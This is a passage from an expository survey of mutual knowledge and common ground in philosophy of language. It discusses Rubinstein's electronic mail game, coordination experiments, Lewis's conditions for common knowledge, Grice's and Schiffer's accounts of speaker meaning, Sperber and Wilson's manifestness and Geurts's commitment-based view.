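Conversation differs from the electronic mail game in ways that make it easier to act on incomplete knowledge. A speaker can usually see that the listener has heard her, and conversations don't produce endless automatic replies. Rubinstein noticed that if the exchange has to stop after a fixed number of messages, the players can coordinate.

Suppose Carl's computer can't reply. Rita then thinks there is a 0.9 probability that her single message arrived. If Carl joins whenever he gets a message, her expected payoff from joining is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. In the original game, she expects a reply, and when none comes, the probability that her message failed rises from 0.1 to 0.53. Allowing unlimited confirmations therefore makes her more hesitant to join. Some realistic changes don't remove the difficulty, however. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's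 conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and that it extends to groups of more than two who never all meet at once.

Errors also do less harm in conversation, because speakers can usually repair them within seconds. Suppose Rita lost only 0.5, instead of 2, by joining at the wrong time. Even after an unanswered first message, her expected payoff from joining would be 9/19 × 1 − 10/19 × 0.5 = 4/19, provided that Carl joined if he had received the message. Step 3 would then fail, and the induction would stop there. In general, the argument works only if the loss is large relative to the gain.

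Implicatures benefit less from this because mistakes about them are harder to notice. But a manager who thinks some reports are unfinished can ask which ones before she cancels her meeting, and she has more reason to ask when a mistake would do more harm.

### Experiments with a messenger and a loudspeaker

Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested whether people's willingness to take a risk together depends on what they know about each other's knowledge. Participants played butchers and bakers in a game described in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). Each could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they got only if the partner also chose to work together.

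The conditions differed in how participants learned about the larger profit. In the private-knowledge condition, a messenger told the participant about it but gave no assurance that the partner knew. In two shared-knowledge conditions, the messenger also said something about what the partner had heard, which added a limited number of levels. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced it to both.

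The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10% of participants tried to work together with private knowledge, and just under half with shared knowledge. Thomas, quoted in *Common/mutual knowledge in the laboratory* (2015), gave slightly different round figures of about 15% with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge.

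Both sides have trouble explaining the result for shared knowledge. About half of the participants took the risk, although a strict reading of the electronic mail game predicts that nobody should. But the loudspeaker raised the figure to 85%, which should not have happened if a few levels were as good as all of them.

Lederman objects that the loudspeaker doesn't isolate mutual knowledge in the technical sense. People may respond to the fact that an announcement is public without representing any series of levels. The messenger's reports may also have been harder to follow. Lederman's survey article *Common Knowledge* discusses a similar contrast. A professor offers each of her students $10 if, without communicating, they all write down the same US state, other than the one they are in. If she announces that she grew up in Maine, they will probably all write "Maine". If she whispers it to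 each student, adding that she is telling everyone but that nobody else knows this, they will probably fail. Someone who thinks four levels are enough can explain this failure by saying that the students don't understand the whisper, or don't trust their classmates to understand it, and so never reach four levels. Lederman cites studies in which people were essentially at chance when they had to remember reports with six nested attitudes.

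Steven Pinker, who worked on the 2014 study, later tested more directly whether people connect public events with nested beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) concede in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that the earlier experiments don't show this, because a public signal might trigger coordination without any thought about other minds. They gave 60 people stories about Edward and Sally, who in one version see a car crash while talking in their shared garden. Readers rated on a 100-point scale how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts. The average rating was 87.7 for the thought that a crash had happened, and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for thoughts with two, four and six levels of knowledge about knowledge.

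Readers also saw a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could follow. They chose between three commentators. The first thought Edward and Sally had such knowledge however many clauses one added, the second thought they didn't, and the third thought there was no way to tell. After the public crash, 63.3% sided with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% when only one character had learned that the other knew. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards seeing a coffee spill. The corresponding figures were 89.5% when the guards saw it openly together and 17.5% when each saw it without knowing about the other.

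The participants judged characters in a story, so the study doesn't show that speakers think about such levels while they talk. People also lose track of the levels easily. While planning the second study, two of the three researchers mistakenly credited a character with two levels of knowledge that he had no grounds for, and the third caught the error.

De Freitas and colleagues say that coordination requires common knowledge, but they use the term to include common *p*-belief. Pinker's book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025) popularized the idea. In an interview with Persuasion, he acknowledged that coordination often succeeds without literal common knowledge, because one option stands out to everyone.

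### The veiled bribe

A driver stopped for speeding tells the police officer that he is in a hurry and asks whether they can settle the matter right now. The officer understands that he is offering a bribe. But the driver hasn't said so, and both of them can go on as if he had only asked about paying the fine. Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee discussed such offers in 2008.

The possible outcomes help explain why the driver chooses these words. If he offered money openly, a corrupt officer would let him go, but an honest one might arrest him. A veiled offer can also persuade a corrupt officer, while an honest one will probably write the ticket. The indirect wording makes misjudging the officer less harmful, so the driver doesn't need to be nearly certain that the officer is corrupt.

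It is less clear what the officer and the driver know about each other, and they may lack some of the higher levels of knowledge. The officer is fairly sure that he has heard an offer but allows that it may have been an innocent question, and the driver is unsure whether the officer has understood. A 2010 study by Lee and Pinker is consistent with this. De Freitas and colleagues report that people in the study were more likely to attribute several levels of knowledge about a speaker's meaning to the parties in a conversation when the speaker blurted it out than when he strongly implied it. On this account, the officer works out what the driver implied without the two having mutual knowledge of it.

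Robert Stalnaker describes such cases differently, allowing that people may mutually believe something that isn't part of their common ground because one of them won't acknowledge it and so won't draw on it in the conversation. The people in the veiled bribe could then have every level of belief, and the case would show only that common ground requires more than mutual belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Stalnaker contradicts himself. He defines common ground as what the parties mutually accept and holds that mutual belief entails mutual acceptance, so anything they mutually believe should already be common ground. He could avoid the contradiction by letting people refuse to accept what they mutually believe, but he would then have to give up that entailment.

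The driver's ability to deny the offer in court doesn't settle which description is right, because he only needs words with an innocent reading, even if he and the officer understood each other perfectly. Once the officer has taken the money, neither can have much doubt about what the driver meant. Lee and Pinker's result is better evidence that levels are missing, but it concerns what observers attribute to the parties, and a lower rating could also mean that every level is present at a lower probability.

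Even if levels are missing, a follower of Schiffer could reply that the driver doesn't strictly *mean* that he is offering a bribe. Schiffer's definition concerns what a speaker intends to make mutually known, and the driver wants to avoid making his offer that plain. This would group him with the bridge player with the fake smile, who wants his boss to misunderstand what he is doing, even though the driver would be happy for a corrupt officer to understand everything. Grice's looser account, on which a speaker may merely be willing to let the listener draw the conclusion, counts the offer as an implicature. On that account, an officer who is only fairly confident of what the driver is suggesting has still understood him.

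## How one shared situation can support every level at once

The driver words his offer so that it never becomes fully open between him and the officer. Most speakers want openness and seem to get it without effort. Two people looking at the same thing together don't stop to ask what each knows about the other's knowledge. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how one such situation can support every level of this knowledge.

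### Lewis's three conditions

Lewis built his account from reasons to believe rather than from beliefs or knowledge. A person can have reason to believe something she has never thought about. In his account, a state of affairs *A* indicates *p* to Ann if having reason to believe that *A* holds would thereby give her reason to believe *p*. For instance, wet pavements indicate to her that it has rained.

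Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes the full definition. Applied to two people, it makes *p* common knowledge between Ann and Bob if some state of affairs *A* holds and meets three conditions:

1. Ann and Bob both have reason to believe that *A* holds.
2. *A* indicates to both of them that both have reason to believe that *A* holds.
3. *A* indicates to both of them that *p*.

Lewis called such a state of affairs a basis for common knowledge. Condition 2 is the hardest to meet, because *A* has to be evidence that both people have evidence of *A*. If Ann reads a correction alone in the newspaper, she learns which film is on, but the correction doesn't indicate to her that Bob has read it too.

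Lewis argued that, given some further premises about how people reason, the three conditions give Ann and Bob reason to believe *p*, reason to believe that both have reason to believe it, and so on without end. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because people can have reason to believe something false.

### The candle on the table

Schiffer's example of such a basis is two people having dinner, facing each other across a table with a conspicuous candle on it. Clark and Marshall call the diners Ann and Bob and identify three assumptions that Ann makes. The simultaneity assumption is that Bob is looking at her and the candle while she is looking at him and the candle. The attention assumption is that he is taking in what he looks at. The rationality assumption is that he would draw the same conclusions as she would in his place.

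Let *A* be this whole scene and *p* the proposition that there is a candle on the table.

- **Level 1.** Ann can see the scene, so she has reason to believe that *A* holds (condition 1). The scene indicates that there is a candle (condition 3), so she has reason to believe *p*. She needs no assumptions about Bob for this.
- **Level 2.** The scene also indicates to Ann that Bob has reason to believe that *A* holds (condition 2). Here she relies on simultaneity and attention, because a man who was staring past her and thinking about work would have missed the scene. By the rationality assumption, he can conclude from it what she concluded at level 1. So she has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe *p*.
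- **Level 3.** Bob can reason about Ann as she has just reasoned about him, since the scene shows him that she is looking and attending. Ann needs only the rationality assumption to see this. So she has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe that she has reason to believe *p*.

Every later level repeats the step from level 2 to level 3. Ann doesn't need new evidence to repeat it, whereas in the Roxy stories each level required another discovery.

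### A gap in the proof

At level 2 of this argument, Ann infers that because Bob has reason to believe in the scene, he also has reason to believe in the candle. Lewis justified this inference by saying that she has reason to think Bob shares her background information and her standards for drawing conclusions from evidence. Vromen points out that Lewis never proved that this is enough, and so treats the inference as an axiom.

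*Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2003) reconstructed Lewis's theory more formally. As Vromen describes their repair, each person accepts her own logic and has reason to believe whatever she can derive in it. Ann has reason to believe that the scene indicates to Bob whatever it indicates to her. A further principle lets her combine this with her evidence that Bob has seen the scene, and conclude that he has reason to believe the candle is there.

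Vromen objects that nobody could then have reasons for two contradictory beliefs, because each person's logic has to be consistent. But people often have such reasons. For example, when Richard Nixon was president, people had a reason to think he was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker, and a reason to think he wasn't, because he was a Republican.

Vromen's own repair uses a logic in which one can reason about reasons and track which reason supports which belief. The logic can therefore capture the word "thereby" in Lewis's definition. Without that word, the candle would indicate to Ann anything she already had reason to believe, such as that Paris is in France. According to the abstract of a later seminar, Vromen's *LIRa session*, the combining principle that Cubitt and Sugden had to assume is a theorem in this logic, and the program Lean 4 has verified the proof.

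Ann does the same thing at the table under either repair, but both show that every level above the first depends on her having reason to think Bob reasons much as she does.

### Finding a basis

The candle is an unusually clear case of copresence, which, according to Clark and Marshall, speakers ordinarily look for using methods they call copresence heuristics. When the evidence is weaker, the speaker has to make stronger assumptions.

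| Grounds | Example | What Ann must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, now | She and Bob are both looking at the candle when she says "this candle" | Simultaneity, attention, rationality |
| Physical, about to happen | She says "this candle" and he turns to look | The same, and that he can find it |
| Physical, in the past | They looked at it earlier and she says "that candle" | The same three, and that he remembers it |
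| Linguistic | She says that she bought a candle, then that "the candle" was expensive | The same three, that he remembers the mention, and that he understood her to be talking about a real candle |
| Indirect | She says that she bought a candle but "the wick" had broken off | As for the candle itself, and that people in their community associate candles with wicks |
| Community membership | She mentions George Washington | That both of them belong to a community and that everybody in it knows of him |

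The assumptions are easy to make when the evidence is physical. If Ann and Bob are looking at a candle together, she seldom has reason to doubt that he is alert and can see it. She has to assume a little more if she only tells him about the candle. If she relies on his being an "educated American", she may be quite unsure how much such a person knows about the geography of Colorado.

How good the evidence is also depends on the proposition it has to support. In the chapter "Common ground" of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) describes standing on a beach with his son and looking at a conch shell. The scene gives both of them excellent evidence that there is a shell, but poor evidence that the shell is six years old.

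Community membership lets strangers assume a great deal about each other, but it raises the regress again, this time about membership itself. If Ann mentions "the library" to Bob because both belong to Stanford University, they need to know mutually that both belong to it. Clark and Marshall suggest that people establish this through copresence in a shared event, such as one of them saying where he works. They can then rely on this knowledge for years.

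The same grounds can support an implicature. If the assistant goes through the pile of reports at the manager's desk while she watches, the scene gives both of them reason to believe, at every level, that he has checked every report, as her inference from "some" requires. His remark can then serve as a basis too. Geurts argues in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* that an ordinary assertion meets Lewis's conditions, because it openly gives the hearer reason to believe what the speaker says.

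Clark and Marshall find indirect support for their proposal in the kinds of phrase speakers use. Pointing words such as "that" go with physical copresence, pronouns mostly go with earlier mention, and proper names go with community knowledge. This pattern fits the proposal well, but it doesn't show that speakers seek mutual knowledge, because they might choose the same phrases if they only kept track of what the listener could see, remember or be expected to know.

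### Definitions that refer to themselves

Lewis's condition 2 contains a loop, because *A* has to indicate something about *A* itself. Harman's definition has a similar loop, because it requires two people to know both *p* and this very fact about themselves, but it leaves out the basis.

The logician Jon Barwise gave the loop a more concrete form. In Lederman's version, Ann and Bob have public information that *p* if they are in an environment that entails both *p* and that they each know they are in it. The restaurant scene entails that there is a candle and that Ann and Bob both know they are in that scene. Both therefore know something that entails that there is a candle. This fact also follows from the scene, so both know something that entails it too, and so on. People who knew everything that followed from their knowledge would therefore have knowledge at every level.

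Barwise thought that a self-referential definition best captured the everyday idea of openness, as Bozdag and Roy (2025) note in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*. Clark prefers Lewis's version, because one can derive Harman's from it but not the other way round. Suppose a father and son both think they mutually believe that the father will be home at six. Each thinks so because he left the other a note, but neither has read the other's. Their beliefs fit Harman's formula, with "believe" in place of "know", but nothing they have both seen supports them.

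Clark concludes that people treat something as common ground only if they think they have a proper shared basis for it. His example supports this as a rule about when people may rely on common ground. It is a weaker objection to Harman's original definition, which requires knowledge, because the father's and son's beliefs match only by luck.

### Two worlds and six arrows

Logicians can show exactly how a finite structure can contain every level. They represent a person's beliefs by the possible worlds those beliefs leave open. An arrow for Ann from one world to another means that, if the first were the real world, the second would fit everything she believed. She believes a proposition if it is true in every world her arrows lead to.

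Geurts uses a graph with three worlds to represent one person's beliefs about his own beliefs at every level. Two worlds are enough for the example of Ann, Bob and the candle. Suppose the candle smells of lavender and Ann has noticed, but Bob has a cold and can't tell.

| | Is there a candle? | Does it smell of lavender? | Ann's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 (the real one) | Yes | Yes | World 1 | Worlds 1 and 2 |
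| World 2 | Yes | No | World 2 | Worlds 1 and 2 |

In world 1, Ann believes that the candle smells of lavender and Bob has no opinion. But every arrow leads to a world with a candle, so both believe there is a candle, whichever world is real. Every arrow therefore leads to a world in which both believe this, so both believe that both believe it. The same reasoning applies to that belief, and so on for every order. Ann and Bob mutually believe whatever is true in every world that can be reached by following one or more of their arrows, in any combination.

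In this kind of model, shared belief that stops at some order takes more structure than shared belief that continues forever. If Ann and Bob shared the belief up to order 6 but not at order 7, the shortest path to a world without a candle would be seven arrows long, so the graph would need at least eight worlds. Stalnaker argues on similar grounds that people can represent belief at every order more easily than belief that stops at some high order. Lederman doubts that extra possibilities take more mental effort. He has no idea how many creatures live on other planets, so his beliefs leave infinitely many possibilities open, and this takes him no effort.

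Geurts thinks the graph makes beliefs too easy to have. People find it hard to think about what others think, yet the model automatically gives them every level of belief about others' beliefs. The model also implies that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so anyone who believes anything believes Pythagoras' theorem. Stalnaker concedes that the theory fits only idealised thinkers. The graph therefore shows that a small structure can represent infinitely many beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that Ann and Bob have them.

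### Checking the levels and having them

Sperber and Wilson objected that nobody has time for infinitely many checks. Geurts's reply relied on a compact definition of mutual knowledge, but it didn't explain how Ann could quickly tell that the definition applied to her and Bob. A basis lets her do this, because at the table she only has to look up and see him looking at the candle. Lewis, in a passage Clark quotes, had already described the series as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

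A basis also leaves Ann with less to remember. Clark and Marshall suggest that she stores only the fact that she and Bob mutually know about the candle, and works out a particular level only if she needs it.

This is fast, but she could be wrong, because she has assumed that Bob is attending and hasn't tested it. Clark imagines a case in which he thinks he and his son mutually believe the shell is a snail's, while his son thinks they mutually believe it is a conch. Neither notices the mismatch until Clark mentions the snail shell and his son asks which one he means.

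Geurts thinks the real difficulty is whether anybody could have infinitely many distinct beliefs, as mutual belief of every order seems to require. An argument like the one about the candle doesn't settle this. Suppose Fred tells Wilma there is beer in the fridge. If Wilma asks herself whether Fred believes she now believes him, she can work out that he does, and go on to the next level in the same way. This shows what she would be entitled to believe if she considered the question, but not that she has considered it or already has the belief.

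Lederman is less troubled by the infinite number of beliefs. He believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly once, that nobody has seen him exactly twice, and so on for every number. He has these infinitely many beliefs because he believes that nobody has ever seen Santa Claus. A belief about a shared scene might support the levels of mutual belief in the same way.

### Knowledge that nobody has thought about

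Schiffer had defended mutual knowledge in a similar way. He trusted that every philosophy don in Oxford knows that his maternal grandmother was never married to Benito Mussolini, even if he has never thought about it. Most of what people know is implicit in this sense, and Schiffer held that the higher levels of mutual knowledge are too. He allowed that a person might need persuading to see that she was entitled to this higher-level knowledge.

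Geurts answers that the don would agree about his grandmother at once, because the inference is immediate. Nobody would agree as readily to having shared knowledge of order 76. The same reply applies to Lederman's example, since Lederman can tell immediately that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly 76 times. The problem with mutual belief is therefore more the depth of its levels than their number.

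Wilby (2010), in *The simplicity of mutual knowledge*, agrees that implicit knowledge isn't enough if mutual knowledge *consists* of the levels. In his example of the two generals who must attack together, knowledge that a general hasn't made explicit to himself can't guide his decision. If he does make it explicit, he has to wonder whether the other general has too, and the regress starts again.

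Wilby's solution is to identify mutual knowledge with the finite base that generates the levels. Schiffer had described such a base. Roughly, Ann and Bob each have a property, such as being a normal, conscious person with open eyes, and having either property is enough to know about the candle and about both properties. Schiffer generated the levels by adding that whenever having either property is enough to know something, it is also enough to know *that* it is enough.

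The clause is too strong because it covers every proposition. Suppose a mirror behind Bob lets Ann see whatever he sees, and he doesn't know this. A waiter comes up behind her. Both know the waiter is coming, but Bob doesn't know that Ann is in a position to know it. This one exception violates the clause, so under Schiffer's definition they don't mutually know about the candle either.

To avoid this, Wilby ties the base to the particular situation and replaces the two properties with one relation between Ann and Bob. He treats this relation as a mental state they literally share, and denies that it can be reduced to what each of them knows. Generals in this relation could simply attack. A nervous general could still work through the levels to reassure himself, much as someone who can count can work out what follows 10,545 without having memorised it.

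This keeps the levels harmless, as Schiffer wanted, but it requires a mental state that belongs to two people at once. Wilby tries to make such a state seem less strange by pointing to infants, who attend to things together with adults well before they can reason about false beliefs. Their behaviour suggests that sharing attention is simple, but it doesn't show that the shared state can't be broken down into separate states in each person.

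Clark makes a point that seems harder to answer, that people who act on their common ground are each acting on their own belief about what is in it. If Ann wrongly thought that Bob was attending to the candle, she would say "this candle" just as confidently as if she were right. Her belief explains her choice of words in both cases, but the shared state exists only when she is right.

### Unlimited reasons and a few beliefs

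Lederman also argues, in an example retold by Bozdag and Roy, that even perfect reasoners lack knowledge of every order. Roman and Columba are on a game show and can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat. They win $1,000 each if both press a button and the boat's mast is taller than 100 cm. If it isn't, or if only one of them presses, whoever pressed pays $100. The mast is 300 cm tall, so the fact that it is taller than 100 cm seems as public between them as any fact could be.

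But nobody can judge height exactly. Suppose estimates can differ by 10 cm and both players know this. For all Roman knows, the mast looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all Columba knew, it would look 280 cm tall to Roman. Twenty such steps bring the estimate down to 100 cm. So their shared knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm stops at around order 20, although neither player has made a mistake or run out of patience.

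If Lederman is right, Barwise's definition has a problem, because it gives perfect reasoners every level of knowledge whenever something is public. Lewis's account is less vulnerable to this objection because it relies on reasons to believe. Bozdag and Roy argue that Roman can have excellent reason to believe that the mast is about 300 cm tall without ruling out 290 cm. The players can therefore have reason to believe at every level that it is taller than 100 cm, even though they don't have knowledge at every level. Bozdag and Roy assume that the scene is a basis in Lewis's sense, so they have shown only that something can be public in his sense when some levels of knowledge are missing.

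*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) instead accepts that ordinary people may lack common knowledge and attributes it to ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind. Lewis's account, by contrast, is meant for ordinary people. He held that anyone with reason to believe something will come to believe it if she is rational enough. Geurts points out that each further level takes more mental effort than the last, so people will form only the first few beliefs, even though they have reason to form endlessly many.

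On this view, the infinitely many conditions apply to Ann and Bob's evidence, and their thoughts can stay simple. The higher levels matter only if one of them starts to have doubts. For example, if Ann wonders whether Bob realises that she has seen him looking at the candle, she can find the answer in the scene in front of her, whereas in the Roxy stories the same question leads her to something Bob doesn't know.

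## Accounts that cut the chain short or build it from something other than belief

Lewis's account explains how one scene can give two people endlessly many reasons for belief. It doesn't explain what a speaker has to intend in order to tell somebody something. Sam, for example, didn't tell Alice anything when he poured water on the attic floor for her to find. Several theorists have looked for a way to rule out all such tricks at once without assuming that people have infinitely many beliefs or intentions.

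### Stopping at three levels

Bach and Harnish keep mutual belief but make it finite. They define it as shared belief of order 3, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Theorists who favour a bounded definition usually want at most a handful of levels, and don't insist on exactly three.

Three levels of belief are enough for an assertion to add to the common ground. Suppose the assistant and the manager believe, to order 3, that he believes some of the reports are ready, as he has just said, and that she now believes it too. If people who believe that they believe something really do believe it, then the two also believe, to order 3, that some of the reports are ready. The same argument works for any other number of levels. It also shows that an assertion adds to the common ground only if the two people already share the beliefs that he is sincere and that she trusts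 him.

The definition also excludes Sam's original trick. Let *q* be the proposition that Sam wants Alice to believe the roof leaks. Both believe *q*, and each believes that the other does. But order 3 requires Alice to believe that Sam believes that she believes *q*, and she doesn't, because she thinks he doesn't know she is watching.

In the later version, Sam glances at Alice's reflection and pretends to think she missed it. Alice now believes that Sam believes that she believes *q*. If both take for granted that Sam knows what he wants, the first gap comes at order 5, where Alice doesn't believe that Sam believes that she believes that he believes that she believes *q*. Requiring three levels of mutual belief therefore doesn't exclude this version, and requiring four wouldn't either.

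Bach and Harnish allow that "spies or deceptive intimates" might have beliefs that match at the first three levels and diverge at the fourth, but they think a whole community couldn't have fourth-level beliefs.

Grice had considered a similar limit for intentions, reasoning that beyond some point a further intention would be too complicated for anyone to have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he and Schiffer shared two doubts about this. The proposal doesn't say where the limit lies, and it makes the definition of communication depend on how much complexity present-day speakers can manage. A defender can reply that a theory of human conversation should reflect human limits. That seems fair for background beliefs, where a rare gap does little harm. It is less convincing for meaning, because a spy who did manage a deception at the fifth level still wouldn't have told his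 victim anything.

### Banning hidden intentions

Grice's preferred solution was to prohibit a certain kind of deceptive intention. Roughly, a speaker means something only if she doesn't intend the listener to be mistaken about how she wants him to reach the conclusion. This single condition excludes every version of Sam's trick, as well as the bridge player with the fake smile, because each involves someone who wants the other person to misjudge what he is up to. Honest speakers don't have to do anything extra to meet it. A small child who tells her father that the cat is hungry meets it because she has hidden nothing from him, whether or not she has any thoughts about what he thinks she thinks.

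Bach and Harnish asked why a definition should forbid intricate deceptions but permit plain lying. Someone who falsely says that the roof leaks has still said it and meant it. But the two kinds of deception differ in what the speaker conceals. A liar conceals that the roof is sound, or that he thinks so, but he is open about what he wants the listener to believe and about wanting her to believe it on his word. Grice can therefore forbid speakers to conceal either of these intentions without banning lies.

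Two other worries about the ban are harder to answer. Schiffer suspected that it would not rule out some of his more intricate examples, and Grice himself saw that it looked ad hoc, since its only apparent purpose was to remove counterexamples.

In "Meaning Revisited" (1982), Grice gave a better reason for ruling out hidden intentions. He suggested that, strictly speaking, a speaker who means something would have all of the infinitely many intentions in the regress. Nobody can have them all, so this is an ideal. When we say that somebody means something, we treat her as if she had reached the ideal, much as we call a plate circular although no plate is a perfect circle. Every speaker falls short of the ideal, but a speaker with a hidden intention is working against it, so we shouldn't treat him as if he had reached it.

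*Grades of meaning* defends a similar position. It agrees with Schiffer that a sufficient set of conditions would be psychologically impossible to fulfil, but takes this as a reason to accept Grice's account, on which meaning is a limit that speakers never reach.

The comparison with a circle has a weakness. We can measure how close a plate is to a true circle, but a speaker with five of the intentions is no closer to having infinitely many than a speaker with three, so we can't judge who is close enough by counting intentions. A more promising test, which is Grice's ban in another form, is whether the speaker would willingly admit her intentions, at whatever level, if the listener asked about them. The child with the hungry cat would, and Sam wouldn't. We therefore still need the ban to decide cases, and the ideal explains why the ban matters.

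### An intention that includes its own recognition

In Grice's 1957 formula, the speaker's intention refers to itself as "this intention". Taken literally, the formula excludes Sam without any added clauses. Harman, who proposed the self-referential definition of mutual knowledge, also defended self-referential intentions, and Bach built his theory of communication on them.

Bach holds that the assistant who implies that some reports are unfinished has a single intention, which succeeds when the manager recognises it. This includes recognising that he intends her to. Sam can't have this kind of intention towards Alice, because she couldn't recognise it without realising that he wanted her to, which he is trying to hide from her. Glancing at her reflection doesn't help him, because he would have to want her to recognise the whole intention, and he is still hiding part of it.

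François Recanati criticised self-referential definitions in *On Defining Communicative Intentions* (1986), and Bach replied the following year. A basic worry about such definitions is that the listener could never finish spelling out the intention she is supposed to recognise. She would have to replace the words "this intention" with a description that contains the same words, and then replace those in turn.

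On Bach's view, the hearer needn't start the regress, because she only has to presume that the speaker intends to communicate something. People often deal with self-reference this way. For example, they can easily follow a note that says "Read this note to the end and then feed the cat", even though it refers to itself.

So a listener can recognise that a speaker is being open with her without listing the levels of his openness, but she still has to work out what he is being open about. Ann might have a self-referential intention that Bob should think of *Monkey Business*, and Bob might still think of *A Day at the Races* because the newspaper misled him. To predict which film Bob will think of, Ann needs beliefs about his beliefs. Bach and Harnish's theory therefore needs both a self-referential intention for the speaker's purpose and bounded mutual belief for the context in which the listener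 interprets it.

### What both people could work out

Sperber and Wilson replaced mutual knowledge with a weaker notion. An assumption is *manifest* to someone at a given time if she can represent it mentally and take it to be true. She may not have thought of it yet but be able to infer it from other things, and it may be false.

Sperber and Wilson's definition of communication has two layers, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A speaker has an informative intention if she intends to make some assumptions manifest, or more manifest, to her audience. She communicates if she does something that makes this intention *mutually* manifest. For example, a man asks his friend how she is feeling, and she takes a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. Both can now see that she wants him to be able to see that she is unwell. She may also want to make vaguer things more manifest to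 him, perhaps that she would rather not stay long, without having a definite list in mind. Grice's definition has difficulty with such vague messages because it relies on a single proposition *p*.

Sperber and Wilson also drop Grice's requirement that the audience form the belief *because* they recognise the intention. Herod showing Salome the head therefore counts as communicating, at the showing end of a scale from showing something to meaning it. Sam doesn't count as communicating because, although what he wants is manifest to Alice, she can't tell that he knows she can see it, and he relies on this.

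Mutual manifestness still involves endless levels, however, because an assumption is mutually manifest only if it is manifest to both people that it is manifest to both, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups it with mutual knowledge and mutual acceptance, whose definitions have the same form but use different states. Sperber and Wilson define manifestness by what a person is able to represent, and nobody is able to represent the 76th level, so that level isn't manifest to anyone. Lewis's reasons to believe don't have this problem, since a person may have a reason that she isn't clever enough to follow up.

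A defender might say that manifestness comes in degrees, as the phrase "more manifest" implies, and that the higher levels gradually become less manifest. That is plausible, but it makes the view a version of bounded mutual belief with no sharp limit. Or the defender might count a level as manifest whenever it follows from what the two people have seen, which is hard to tell apart from Schiffer's claim that mutual knowledge is mostly implicit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Sperber and Wilson may have misjudged the mutual-knowledge view. They seem to have assumed that knowing each level means forming a separate representation of it, whereas the early proponents of mutual knowledge had in mind a series of inferences that people could draw. Mutual manifestness has the real advantage of allowing for error and vagueness, but it doesn't clearly escape the regress of conditions.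 Sperber and Wilson's claim that listeners choose an interpretation by a least-effort procedure is a separate proposal.

### Commitments to one another

Bart Geurts, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, builds common ground out of commitments, which are relations between people rather than states of mind. *Intention and commitment in speech acts* (Harris 2019) explains the idea. If the assistant has a commitment to the manager that *p* is true, he has to act consistently with *p*. She may rely on *p* and hold him responsible for the consequences if it proves false. He can have such a commitment without suspecting it.

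Two people *share* a commitment to *p* if each has committed to the other that *p* is true. A listener can accept a speaker's commitment without sharing it. In one of Geurts's examples, Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. Barney, who has never seen a squirrel in the neighbourhood, asks whether Fred is sure. Barney hasn't committed himself to Fred's claim, but he has committed himself to Fred's being committed to it, and he can't later act as if Fred had never made it.

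Geurts's Acceptance principle makes this a general rule. If one person is committed to a second to the truth of *p*, then the second is committed to the first to the truth that this commitment exists. Geurts supports the rule with the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's observation about promises. If Fred tells Wilma that he will mow the lawn and she answers that he must be joking, he hasn't acquired a commitment she can hold him to. Listeners usually accept with a nod or an "mhm", and speakers often take acceptance for granted when nobody objects.

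Geurts derives from this principle the theorem that a shared commitment is already mutual at every level. Let A(*p*) mean that the assistant has a commitment to the manager that *p* is true, and M(*p*) that the manager has the same commitment to the assistant. The first steps of the derivation are as follows.

1. They share a commitment to *p*, so A(*p*) and M(*p*) both hold.
2. By Acceptance, A(*p*) gives M(A(*p*)), and M(*p*) gives A(M(*p*)). Each is committed to the existence of the other's commitment.
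3. Geurts also assumes that anyone who is committed to *p* is committed to being so committed, a principle he calls Stacking. This gives A(A(*p*)) and M(M(*p*)).
4. Each of them is now committed to both A(*p*) and M(*p*), and so to the proposition that they share a commitment to *p*. Call this proposition *p*₁. Then A(*p*₁) and M(*p*₁) both hold.
5. Step 4 has the same form as step 1, with *p*₁ in place of *p*. The argument therefore repeats and yields a shared commitment to *p*₂, the proposition that they share a commitment to *p*₁, and so on without end.

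Geurts says that the theorem follows from Acceptance alone. Under his definition of the levels, it also needs Stacking, because Acceptance never yields A(A(*p*)). He endorses Stacking, so the theorem still holds. Together, the two principles yield a second theorem: when only one person is committed to a claim, both are mutually committed to the fact of that person's commitment. For example, Fred and Barney disagree about the squirrel, but they are mutually committed to the fact that Fred has vouched for his claim.

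Infinitely many commitments are less troubling than infinitely many beliefs, because people can be bound by things they have never thought about. For example, a tenant who signs a lease is bound even by the clauses she didn't read.

The theorem depends on the two people being committed to each other. Geurts points out that sharing a commitment could instead mean that both people have made it to the same third person, in which case shared commitments wouldn't have to be mutual. For example, two assistants might each assure the manager that the printer works, without either knowing that the other has done so.

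On this account, Sam hasn't told Alice anything because he has made no commitment to her. He gave her nothing to accept, and if the roof turned out to be sound, she couldn't complain that he had said otherwise. The number of levels at which he deceived her doesn't matter. Geurts suggests that the driver's veiled bribe is a case of mutual belief without mutual commitment, which avoids the contradiction he found in Stalnaker's description. But the officer understood the driver, so understanding is possible without commitment.

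### Understanding and its social result

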